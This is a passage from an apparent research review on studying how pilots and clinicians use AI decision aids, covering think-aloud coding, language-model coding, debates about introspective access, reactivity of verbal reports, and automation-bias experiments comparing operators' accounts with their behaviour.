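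If coders assign a strategy only when a person's words support it, and those words are accurate, the count is a lower bound on how often people used that strategy, because coders miss unspoken uses. This is mostly true of confirmation and fallback. The count for "ignore" is closer to an upper bound, because it includes every decision in which someone used the advice without mentioning it. In the 2023 sepsis study, 45 decisions showed no visible influence from the advice, so at most 45 were free of it, provided the coders did not read influence into remarks where there was none.

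Starting-point counts can be too low or too high. They miss pilots who silently took the top recommendation, but they may include pilots like Ines, who had an unspoken plan and only appeared to begin with the system's answer. Unspoken plans therefore make confirmation look rarer and starting points more common, which would exaggerate the backward reasoning Zhang and colleagues were looking for.

Coding silence as non-use can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a recommendation reassures 12 of 16 pilots in a calm situation and 12 of 16 in an urgent one. Nine of the 12 mention being reassured in the calm situation, but in the urgent one they are busy and only three do. The study would report that confirmation fell from nine pilots to three under time pressure, even though it stayed at 12. This is a particular problem for research on time-critical decisions because the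 conditions that interest researchers most are also likely to affect how much people say.

A researcher could instead code silent cases as unknown and report a range. If three of the 16 pilots in the urgent situation say they felt reassured, two say they ignored the recommendation, and 11 don't mention it, then between three and 14 used it as confirmation. In the 2023 study, the three silent decisions in the "ignore" group would be coded as unknown. In the 2026 study, the researchers asked doctors who stopped talking for a while what they were thinking, which should have reduced the number of silent cases.

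If analysts drop silent cases, their results describe only the occasions on which people talked. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles, and a voice detector reminded them to speak if they went quiet. The researchers still had to exclude 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts (19%) because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Some silent recordings did not look silent in the transcripts, because the transcription software tends to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you."

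### Coding by language model

Coding by hand is slow, which is one reason these studies are small. Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether language models could do it instead. In each puzzle, people combined four numbers to make 24. The models turned what people said into a diagram of the steps they had tried, in order. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts the same way. They then measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's diagram into another's.

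All seven models agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, but the best three models' scores overlapped a good deal with the human ones. The humans needed just over eight hours on average to code 50 attempts. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74.

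Newer models may well come closer to human coders, but they won't make coded cockpit decisions checkable in the way coded arithmetic is. A program can check whether an arithmetic step is possible, such as whether 8 × 3 is 24, and the researchers used one to send faulty diagrams back for correction. There is no equivalent check on whether a recommendation confirmed a pilot's plan.

Results for codes that need more interpretation vary widely:

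- In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), one researcher and several language models coded people's written interpretations at moments of decision. Kappa between the researcher and the individual models ranged from 0.42 to 0.50.
- In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, asking an instructed model to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60. It still matched every code in only 47% of documents.
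- In *Conduct Under Pressure*, six language models applied a detailed codebook to 198 new transcripts. For one feature of the conversations, their kappa with the author's own labels was between 0.84 and 0.91.

These tasks are too different to rank the models by, and none involved operators using advice. The last paper attributes its improvement to the codebook rather than to the models' general ability. This suggests that a clear rule for distinguishing advice used as confirmation from advice used as a starting point would help automatic coding at least as much as a better model would. Automatic coding would also need to be tested in each new setting. In *Large Language Models Generalize SRL Prediction to New Languages*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues found that automatic coding of students' think-aloud for signs of how they managed their own learning carried over to new languages but not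 to new subject areas.

Besides agreement with a human coder, another possible test is whether speech helps to predict people's later choices. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used this test. For each of 72 people, a language model wrote two mathematical models of how they chose between gambles, one from their choices alone and one from their choices and what they had said. For 43 of the 72 people, adding the speech improved predictions of choices that the language model had not seen, and the average improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. So the speech contained useful information about how people chose, at least for gambles, although a remark can help to predict a choice without accurately explaining it.

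## What people can report about their own thinking

Coders can only work with what people were able to say, so their counts depend on how much people know about their own decisions. Psychologists have debated how much people know for decades, and two papers from 1977 and 1980 are still central to the debate. The papers conflict less than researchers often suggest when they cite the 1977 paper as proof that people cannot explain their own choices and the 1980 paper as proof that thinking aloud gives a sound record of thought. Both imply that an expert who glances at a recommendation may have little to say about it.

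### Explaining a choice with a theory

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, although it feels to them like looking inward.

Their best-known evidence comes from a mock consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have affected it, almost everyone said no.

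In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

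Those reasons may have been true for many of them. If 10% would have given the word without the cue, about half of those who gave it with the cue would have done so anyway. Similarly, most pilots chose Paris after the engine failure even without a recommendation, so a pilot who said a recommendation had not changed his choice would probably have been right. Comparing groups can show that something influenced some people, but not which ones.

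When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them, but these claims did not match the real effects. For some words, no students claimed an influence, and for others, the number who claimed one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

In an anchoring experiment that more closely resembles taking AI advice, sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in three psychology experiments. Some of them first heard how one student had behaved. This example strongly influenced their guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but they reported relying on it moderately every time. Similarly, a doctor might say she relied on an AI "somewhat" regardless of how much it influenced her decision.

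Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory behind these findings. Women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts in the file or the instructions, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or would be meeting the participant later. Participants then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would affect their judgment.

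| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the outsiders (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. For the other ratings, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

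"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) predicts that people will correctly report what caused a judgement when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible and has few plausible rivals. It predicts that they will be especially likely to miss what it calls the mechanics of judgement, such as the effects of order, position and anchoring. All three may partly explain the influence of a recommendation at the top of a list.

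Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different facts. Nisbett and Wilson think this is because these professionals have learned formal rules about which facts should count. Pilots learn such rules too, so a pilot who says he compared the options and weighed their risks may be describing the FOR-DEC procedure he was taught rather than what he did that day.

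### Voicing what is already in mind

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose that people can directly report what is in their short-term memory when they speak. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Some of these also pass into long-term memory, and people can retrieve some of those later.

They distinguished three levels of verbalisation according to how much extra work speaking takes:

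- *Level 1:* The person voices something already in verbal form. Paul reads "Nantes" and says it.
- *Level 2:* The person puts something non-verbal into words. Paul sees on the map that Nantes is close and says so.
- *Level 3:* The person has to select, explain or infer something. Paul says why he prefers Nantes, or reports each time the system influences him.

They predicted that Level 1 would not affect the person's thinking and that Level 2 might slow it without changing its course. Level 3 can change the thinking because it makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. The exact instruction therefore matters. A pilot who is asked only to think aloud can stay at Levels 1 and 2, but one who has to mention every use of the AI must monitor her own behavior as well as the aircraft.

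Some mental steps never enter short-term memory, so people cannot report them. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate products because they have to remember them, while someone adding 3 and 4 just retrieves 7 and has no intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon argued that as people automate a process through practice, it becomes much faster and its intermediate steps stop entering short-term memory. A novice may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert cannot. People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, even if they are attending to something they could report.

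When people say aloud what they are attending to, their words can match their actions very closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people could report what they were about to do, but not that they knew what had led them to adopt the rule.

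### How much the two positions disagree

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and how they evaluate things, and that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that their own model predicts people can report exactly these things. They also accept that people guess when asked about something they never attended to.

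Many of the questions in the 1977 paper could not be answered from memory. A shopper who saw the stockings in one arrangement had no memory of how she would have chosen in another, so she could only theorise about the effect of position. Other questions were asked too late, or were easier to answer from a general theory than by trying to remember.

The two papers also interpret the same experiment differently. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which does not help people solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped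 and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that people pick a plausible cause. Ericsson and Simon point to another of Maier's results: everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint, and those who didn't mention it said the solution came to them all at once. They think the hint was in these people's short-term memory too briefly for them to report it. This explains the omissions well, but it explains less well why people credited the useless hint, so Nisbett and Wilson's theory still seems necessary.

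Researchers still disagree about whether people can ever observe the process that links one thought to the next. Nisbett and Wilson doubted it but conceded that their experiments could not rule it out, since they had not interrupted people in mid-thought or trained them to pay attention to their thinking. For research on advice, this disagreement matters less than the warning both sides give, that people can report what they attended to much better than they can report what influenced them.

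### What an expert could say about a glance

Suppose Ines already has Nantes in mind. She glances at the tablet for half a second, sees Nantes at the top and turns towards Nantes. Ericsson and Simon estimate that recognising something familiar can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and they think the steps of recognition never reach short-term memory. The name itself probably does reach it, so Ines could say "Nantes, good" if she spoke at that moment. But if seeing the name leads straight to her next action, she may have started that action before she says anything.

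An interview after the task would capture even less of an expert's thinking than a report made during it. Ericsson and Simon estimate that people need eight to ten seconds of processing to store a new combination of familiar items in long-term memory. An expert who chooses Nantes and then sees that the system also ranked it first would have to store such a combination, and half a second may be too short to do so. A novice who read down the list would have more to report, both during the task and afterwards. Researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that experts use recommendations less than novices do, because experts say less about them.

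Suppose someone asks Ines afterwards why she chose Nantes. If Nisbett and Wilson's theory is right, she would probably mention the runway and the weather, which are good reasons for choosing an airport. Whether she also mentioned the recommendation would depend on whether she believes that recommendations sway experienced pilots. A colleague who had never seen her decide should give much the same answer.

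Researchers could test this prediction by asking uninvolved pilots to guess how a recommendation would affect someone in Ines's position. Her account would count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it matched her behaviour better than their guesses did. None of the three main studies of pilots and clinicians included this comparison.

Some strategies are easier to report than others. Starting point and fallback are defined mainly by which option a person considered first, and both theories allow that people can report this if they speak at the time. Confirmation also includes a claim about cause, in this case that Ines became more confident *because* the system agreed. She could know that her choice came first and that she now felt sure, and still be wrong about what reassured her. "The AI had no effect on me" is purely a claim about causes, so coders have the least reason to take it at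 face value.

### Objections and later experiments

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's paper never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of its experiments relied on unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. They suggested that psychologists study when people have such access instead of arguing about whether they do.

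Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants might have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but said that their own predictions of what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

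The stocking experiment has a further weakness. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. In that case, position mattered only because it set the order of viewing. A shopper who thought "this pair seems at least as good as the last one" could truthfully deny choosing it for its position, and could perhaps have described how she compared the pairs if the interviewers had asked.

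*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the experiment, objects more generally that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Shoppers who were wrong about why they chose a pair may still have been right about what went through their minds while choosing. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is less helpful to someone studying advice, who often wants to know whether the recommendation was a cause of the decision.

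Newer experiments give sceptics stronger evidence. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In the study, 80 people looked at 15 pairs of photographed faces, for four seconds each, and picked the more attractive face in each pair. Each person explained six of these choices, but for three of them the experimenters had secretly swapped the photographs, so the person was looking at the face they had rejected.

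People detected 27.5% of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices, using counts of different kinds of words and a statistical measure of meaning, and found very few differences. In an earlier version of the experiment, independent raters had judged explanations of swapped and real choices to be equally emotional, specific and certain.

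This is good evidence that a detailed and confident reason may not be the real one. It does not show that people's explanations of their real choices were false, because someone looking at a photograph can find nice eyes in either face. Choosing between strangers' faces also has no consequences, and a pilot would surely notice if the tablet sent her to a different airport from the one she chose. A subtler risk is that if the table of airports is still on the screen during an interview, a pilot can read good reasons off it whether or not she considered them when she made the decision.

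Other researchers are more optimistic about self-knowledge. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and found much of it weak, partly because experimenters had tested people's awareness poorly. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues studied choices between options that differ in several attributes, and found that people knew more about how they chose than the older experiments suggest. A pilot who compares airports by runway, weather and fuel is making this kind of choice. But she might know exactly how much weight she gave to fuel and still not know whether the word "recommended" made her look first at the airport it was attached to.

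Timothy Wilson remained sceptical. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, argue that much of the mind is inaccessible however hard people introspect. For example, a long run makes joggers overestimate the slope of a hill when they describe it in words, but they can still tilt a board accurately to match it. This example concerns perception, though, where Ericsson and Simon would also expect people to have little to report.

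These studies suggest that people report least accurately on influences nobody would think of, such as the order of a list, and most accurately on facts they deliberately compared. A recommendation lies somewhere between the two, because it is visible and obviously relevant but can also draw attention to one option before any deliberate comparison begins.

### Whether talking changes the decision

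Even an accurate report of a decision is misleading if speaking changed the decision. Psychologists call this effect *reactivity*. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) reviews 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (the average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, where zero means no relationship). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. All the methods tended to make tasks take longer.

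Thinking aloud slows people down, but the size of the delay varies. In a 1973 experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who thought aloud took about 50% longer to work out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, but solved as many problems. In a comparison covering 423 people in ten online studies, MeasuringU, a company that researches usability testing, found an average delay of about 20%. A decision that takes two minutes in silence would take 24 seconds longer at the lower rate and a minute longer at the higher one.

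All the pilots in Zhang's study thought aloud, so this kind of delay does not by itself explain why they were faster with some versions of the tablet aid than with others. It could distort those comparisons if one version gave pilots more to talk about. It also probably made the recorded times longer than they would be in a real cockpit.

An average effect near zero may also result from opposing effects that cancel out. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested 24 students on four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles. It had no significant effect on accuracy in anagrams or visual puzzles, or in the four tasks combined. Only six students did each task under each condition, so these figures are rough.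 But Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict the improvement with gambles, which is the task most like choosing between airports. Thinking aloud may make people compare options more carefully.

*Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) describes a 2011 review that included 12 think-aloud studies with time limits and 35 without. The effect of thinking aloud on performance did not differ between the two sets. The reviewers took this to mean that the time limits had been generous enough, so the result is weak evidence about emergencies.

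Hertzum and Holmegaard also ran their own experiment, in which 32 people tried to break four-digit codes, half of them while thinking aloud. On some codes they had only 25 seconds per guess. The time limit did not change the effect of thinking aloud, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest change. Interruptions did change the effect. When a sound, a signal on the screen or both called people to a second task every 15 to 25 seconds, those thinking aloud took longer to respond. A recommendation that appears while a doctor is in mid-sentence is a similar interruption, so thinking aloud could make her slower to take it in.

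Asking people for reasons is more likely to change their thinking than asking them to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which people solved a disk-and-peg puzzle in fewer moves when they had to give a reason for each one. In another, psychologists making clinical judgements took two or three times as long when an experimenter pressed them to explain, and appear to have changed how much weight they gave to different facts. If a researcher asked a pilot why she was choosing Hanover, the question might make her think of the traffic there. She would then decide better than she would have alone, and the researcher would underestimate overreliance on the AI.

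Giving reasons can also worsen performance under time pressure. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who stayed silent. People who only thought aloud scored in between, not detectably different from either group. Explaining may help when people have time to use the extra thought, but hurt performance when the situation gets worse while they talk.

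### Four ways to ask

Researchers studying time-critical decisions mostly choose between four methods, which draw on different memories.

| Method | Memory it draws on | Cost in a timed task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent think-aloud | Short-term memory | Slows the task and competes with other talk | Misses automatic steps and stops when people are busy |
| Retrospective report | Short-term memory if immediate, otherwise long-term memory | None while deciding, unless people prepare for the questions | People forget, and fill the gaps |
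| Replay of video or gaze | Long-term memory, with the recording as a cue | None while deciding, but a long session afterwards | The recording can suggest an answer |
| Critical decision method | Long-term memory of a real incident | None | Brief or routine uses of advice are unlikely to survive |

Of the four methods, concurrent think-aloud is the best at establishing whether the operator's own judgment or the AI's advice came first, which is the main difference between using advice as confirmation and using it as a starting point. It suits simulations better than real work, because a pilot cannot think aloud while talking to air traffic control, and a doctor leading a trauma team has to give instructions. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a think-aloud record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

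A retrospective report does not interfere with the decision, but its quality depends heavily on the timing and wording of the question. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking about one specific occasion immediately afterwards. If researchers wait until the end and ask how people generally did the task, participants have to combine several decisions into one description and may rely on a theory of how the task should be done. The trauma study and the study of pilots both relied on general questions of this kind.

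Even reports given immediately after a task can be incomplete. In a 1989 experiment, Russo and colleagues had students describe their thoughts as soon as they finished each problem, and found substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks. They compared these reports with what students said while thinking aloud. This standard is imperfect because thinking aloud changed how well students did on two of the tasks.

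In one method, Russo and colleagues showed students the problem again with a replay of their own eye movements on top. Such a replay can remind a pilot that she looked at the recommendation before the weather. But seeing where she looked may also lead her to infer that the recommendation influenced her. Russo and colleagues made such inferences more likely by asking students to explain why they had looked where they did, and they advise readers to treat those reports sceptically. It would be safer to ask only what the person remembers thinking at that point.

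The *critical decision method* is an interview about a difficult incident from the person's own work. It grew out of the kind of interviews Klein and colleagues did with fire officers. The interviewer asks the person to tell the story, builds a timeline, and then goes back over each decision to ask about cues, goals and alternatives. The method adapts John Flanagan's older critical incident technique. In Flanagan's work, pilots back from combat recalled a particular occasion when they had felt severe disorientation or vertigo, and what they "saw, heard, or felt" beforehand. Ericsson and Simon approve of Flanagan's technique because participants recall a specific event and the researcher does the theorising.

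Of the four methods, only the critical decision method can cover real emergencies that nobody could have planned to record. It is poorly suited to studying routine use of advice because people choose incidents they remember, and they are more likely to remember an AI that disagreed with them or failed than one that agreed. These interviews would therefore tend to overstate how often advice challenges people and understate how often it reassures them. The interviewer also asks some questions, such as what a novice would have done, that require people to theorize rather than remember.

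Researchers can combine these methods, but the order matters because a specific question reveals what the researcher is looking for. Ericsson and Simon consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence than agreement with a question. In a simulation, a pilot could think aloud while deciding and then say what she remembers of that one decision. The researcher should replay her gaze only after that, and should ask last whether the recommendation influenced her, so that the question can't shape her other answers about that decision. It could still shape her answers about the next one, because she will expect it again.

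## Where operators' accounts and their behaviour differ

Researchers can check what people say about using an aid only if they also recorded what those people did. Most studies that recorded both used simulators, and several predate today's AI and relied on aids that displayed scripted messages. They are still useful because the researchers chose when the aid would be wrong, so they knew what a person would have found by checking it.

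### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a false alert. They use the term *automation bias* to mean relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and checking it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which researchers reminded pilots before simulated flights that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the central warning message. During the flight, the message falsely indicated a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

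False memories may help explain this apparent contradiction between pilots' words and actions. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recounts that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" as confirming the fire, though none had been present. Mosier calls this *phantom memory*. A pilot who believes he saw other signs of fire can consistently say both that a message alone is not enough and that he was right to shut down the engine. His account of his reasoning follows from his mistake about the evidence he had.

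The false memory could have formed when the pilots read their instruments, or later. Mosier describes a tendency to see what one expects, which would mean that the pilots misread their instruments during the flight. Or they may have forgotten what they looked at and later inferred, from having shut down the engine, that they must have had good reason. The pilots gave their accounts after flying, so their accounts can't show which happened. A think-aloud record could help, because a pilot who misread a normal temperature as high might say at the time that it was high.

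Some of the phantom memories may also have been excuses made out of professional pride. A pilot who has just shut down a healthy engine, and who knows the rule about needing other signs, has a strong motive to say that he checked. But nothing in Mosier's account suggests that the pilots were insincere. Of the three reasons for silence, forgetting fits best, and the pilots would have filled the gap with a plausible story. If they misread the instruments, though, forgetting would not explain their reports, because they never had an accurate memory.

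A pilot's phantom memory misleads researchers coding interviews more than saying nothing would. A pilot who acted on the message alone would seem to have started from it and then checked it against other instruments. Interviews could therefore make people's use of automation look more careful than it was.

The questionnaire answers are weaker evidence of self-deception than they first appear, because they mainly show that pilots knew the rule. People can evidently know that they should check an automated aid and still not do it. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation with an aid that gave six wrong directives. Students told in training that they could check the directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six, and those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a detectable difference.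 Adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not help either. Only students taught about the errors people typically make with such aids did better, following 2.59.

### Opening the right data and missing what they showed

The pilots' instruments were always in view, so it was hard to tell which ones a pilot had consulted. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task in which people had to click to see each reading. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds, and for the hardest faults by also trying a control. They had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong and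 told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

In earlier experiments by Bahner, Manzey and others, which used essentially the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, which suggested that people who trust an aid stop looking at the information they need to check it.

The first experiment in 2012 showed that skipped checks only partly explain why people follow wrong advice. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave 42 students a wrong one, and 18 of them followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly. Seven of the 18 who followed the aid had skipped some checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong.

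Timing suggests that the students who followed the wrong advice had missed the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to trust the aid. They kept to their usual pace, while students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

Manzey and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment with 88 students. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what the critical relations between them were. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

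| What the 11 students had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out some of the necessary checks | 6 |
| Opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened everything and could report the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four who misreported said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. That is what they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the flow was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other. The student who knew about the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid.

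By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked. This comparison makes the researchers' explanation look slightly stronger than it is, because noticing a contradiction makes people think about a reading and remember it. But the students were questioned immediately afterwards, so they had little time to forget. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can look at information without taking it in, and that this is a separate form of automation bias from not looking or from knowingly discounting what they see. The conclusion is plausible, though it rests on very few people.

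The mistaken nitrogen readings resemble the pilots' phantom memories. In both cases people reported the evidence they would have seen if the automation had been right. The students made this mistake within moments and had no professional reputation to protect, which makes it more likely that some of the pilots also misperceived their instruments during the flight.

Of the three reasons for silence, these results come closest to a lack of access, but the students lacked access to a reading, not necessarily to their own reasons. Nobody asked them whether the aid had influenced them, and some might readily have said that they followed it because the flow looked normal. A coder listening to them think aloud would have heard "nitrogen flow is fine", seen the matching click in the log, and recorded a check. The coder would have found the mistake only by comparing the student's description of the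 reading with its true value.

### What eye tracking can establish

A click shows that someone asked for a reading, but they may not have read it. Eye tracking is better evidence because it records where they looked, but people can look at a reading without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens in which pilots in a simulator looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about which mode the system was in.

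How long people look is more informative than whether they look. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2008 study of pilots in which experts paid more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and those who paid more attention made more accurate decisions. A long look at a reading that contradicts the recommendation is fairly good evidence that the pilot noticed something, but not that she understood it.

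Gaze data can also be compared with what people say about an AI's usefulness. In the mannequin simulation reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But how useful they rated the AI's explanations was unrelated to how much they looked at them. The ratings may have been inaccurate, or good explanations may have taken less time to read. The result is a reason not to rely on either measure alone, but it does not show that physicians were unaware of how they used the explanations.

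Eye tracking is better at ruling out the influence of AI advice than at proving it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report that observers of the simulated formaldehyde plant saw several participants miss the AI's suggestions at first. If an operator acts before noticing a suggestion, she is right to say that it had no effect on that action. She has left nothing out, so none of the three reasons for silence applies to her. Her words alone would not reveal this, but eye tracking could show that she had not looked at the suggestion before she acted.

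The plant study also shows that behavioural records can be incomplete. Participants were supposed to click a button to acknowledge each AI suggestion but often forgot, so a count of those clicks would have missed some uses of the AI.

### How much influence people felt

Skitka compared people's opinion of an aid with their use of it. Forty students did a 100-event flight task with the aid, and 40 did it without. Those with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. They guessed that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, while the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives on average, and almost a quarter followed all six. Judging by their opinions alone, one would have expected them to check the aid's directives much more.

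However, these students may have understood their own behaviour. They were tracking a moving target with a joystick, and each gauge event disappeared after ten seconds, so a student who thought the aid was right four times out of five might knowingly have taken the shortcut. Estimating the aid's reliability is also different from reporting how one used it, so this mismatch supports none of the three reasons for silence.

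Skitka's students relied on the aid more than their opinion of it suggested, but Manzey and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. In their second experiment, some students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start, and their trust in the aid fell sharply. Their trust ratings partly recovered over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses, but the students did not relax their checking. Across the session, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not experienced an early failure. Researchers should therefore not treat ratings of trust as a measure of use.

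In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) gave five experienced air traffic controllers advice on keeping aircraft apart, labelled as coming from either a person or automation. In questionnaires the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser, but their behaviour in the simulation showed no such preference. Their answers may have reflected whom they thought a controller *ought* to trust. With only five controllers, the difference may also mean very little.

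In another of Westin's experiments, sixteen experienced controllers solved the same traffic conflict four times without realising it was the same one. The system later recommended either their own earlier solution or a colleague's contrasting one. They accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases.

Westin analysed how controllers solved repeated conflicts and found that they were consistent about the broad approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but inconsistent about details, such as whether to turn it left or right. A controller who rejected his own earlier solution may therefore have known his strategy but wanted to turn the aircraft the other way this time. Even an accurate account of one decision may not predict what the same expert will do when the same situation recurs.

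Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested directly whether people know how far an AI has changed their judgements. They asked participants to estimate the AI's influence, compared the estimates with the actual change, and found that participants underestimated it. This is better evidence than the pilots' phantom memories that people lack access to what influenced them, because the researchers asked about the influence itself. However, participants may also have given low estimates because they wanted to seem independent. The participants were not experts making decisions in an emergency, so an operator's awareness could be better or worse than theirs.

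People also withhold thoughts they could easily report. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used chatbots for everyday tasks and privately noted why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. One user asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The user privately noted that it felt generic and overlooked the conference the trip was for, but the user's next message didn't mention this and just asked for a structured breakdown.

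The users' 10,174 notes differed in meaning from their messages, and leading language models had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation. Giving a model the notes improved its predictions of users' behaviour by 42% in relative terms. This is good evidence that users had thoughts they were aware of but did not voice. However, they were talking to a chatbot and had not been asked to think aloud, and nobody was in danger. Pilots who are thinking aloud probably withhold less deliberately, but they also have less time to speak.

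### When accounts matched behaviour

Some people described their reliance quite accurately, even in answer to general questions asked afterwards. At the end of Skitka's experiment, students rated how far the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the tasks. Those who gave higher ratings had followed more of the aid's wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it failed to announce (0.44).

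Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives also followed fewer of them (correlation −0.44). Skitka's summary wrongly states that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report clearly show the opposite. Sceptical students may have checked more, or students who checked more may have found more errors and become sceptical.

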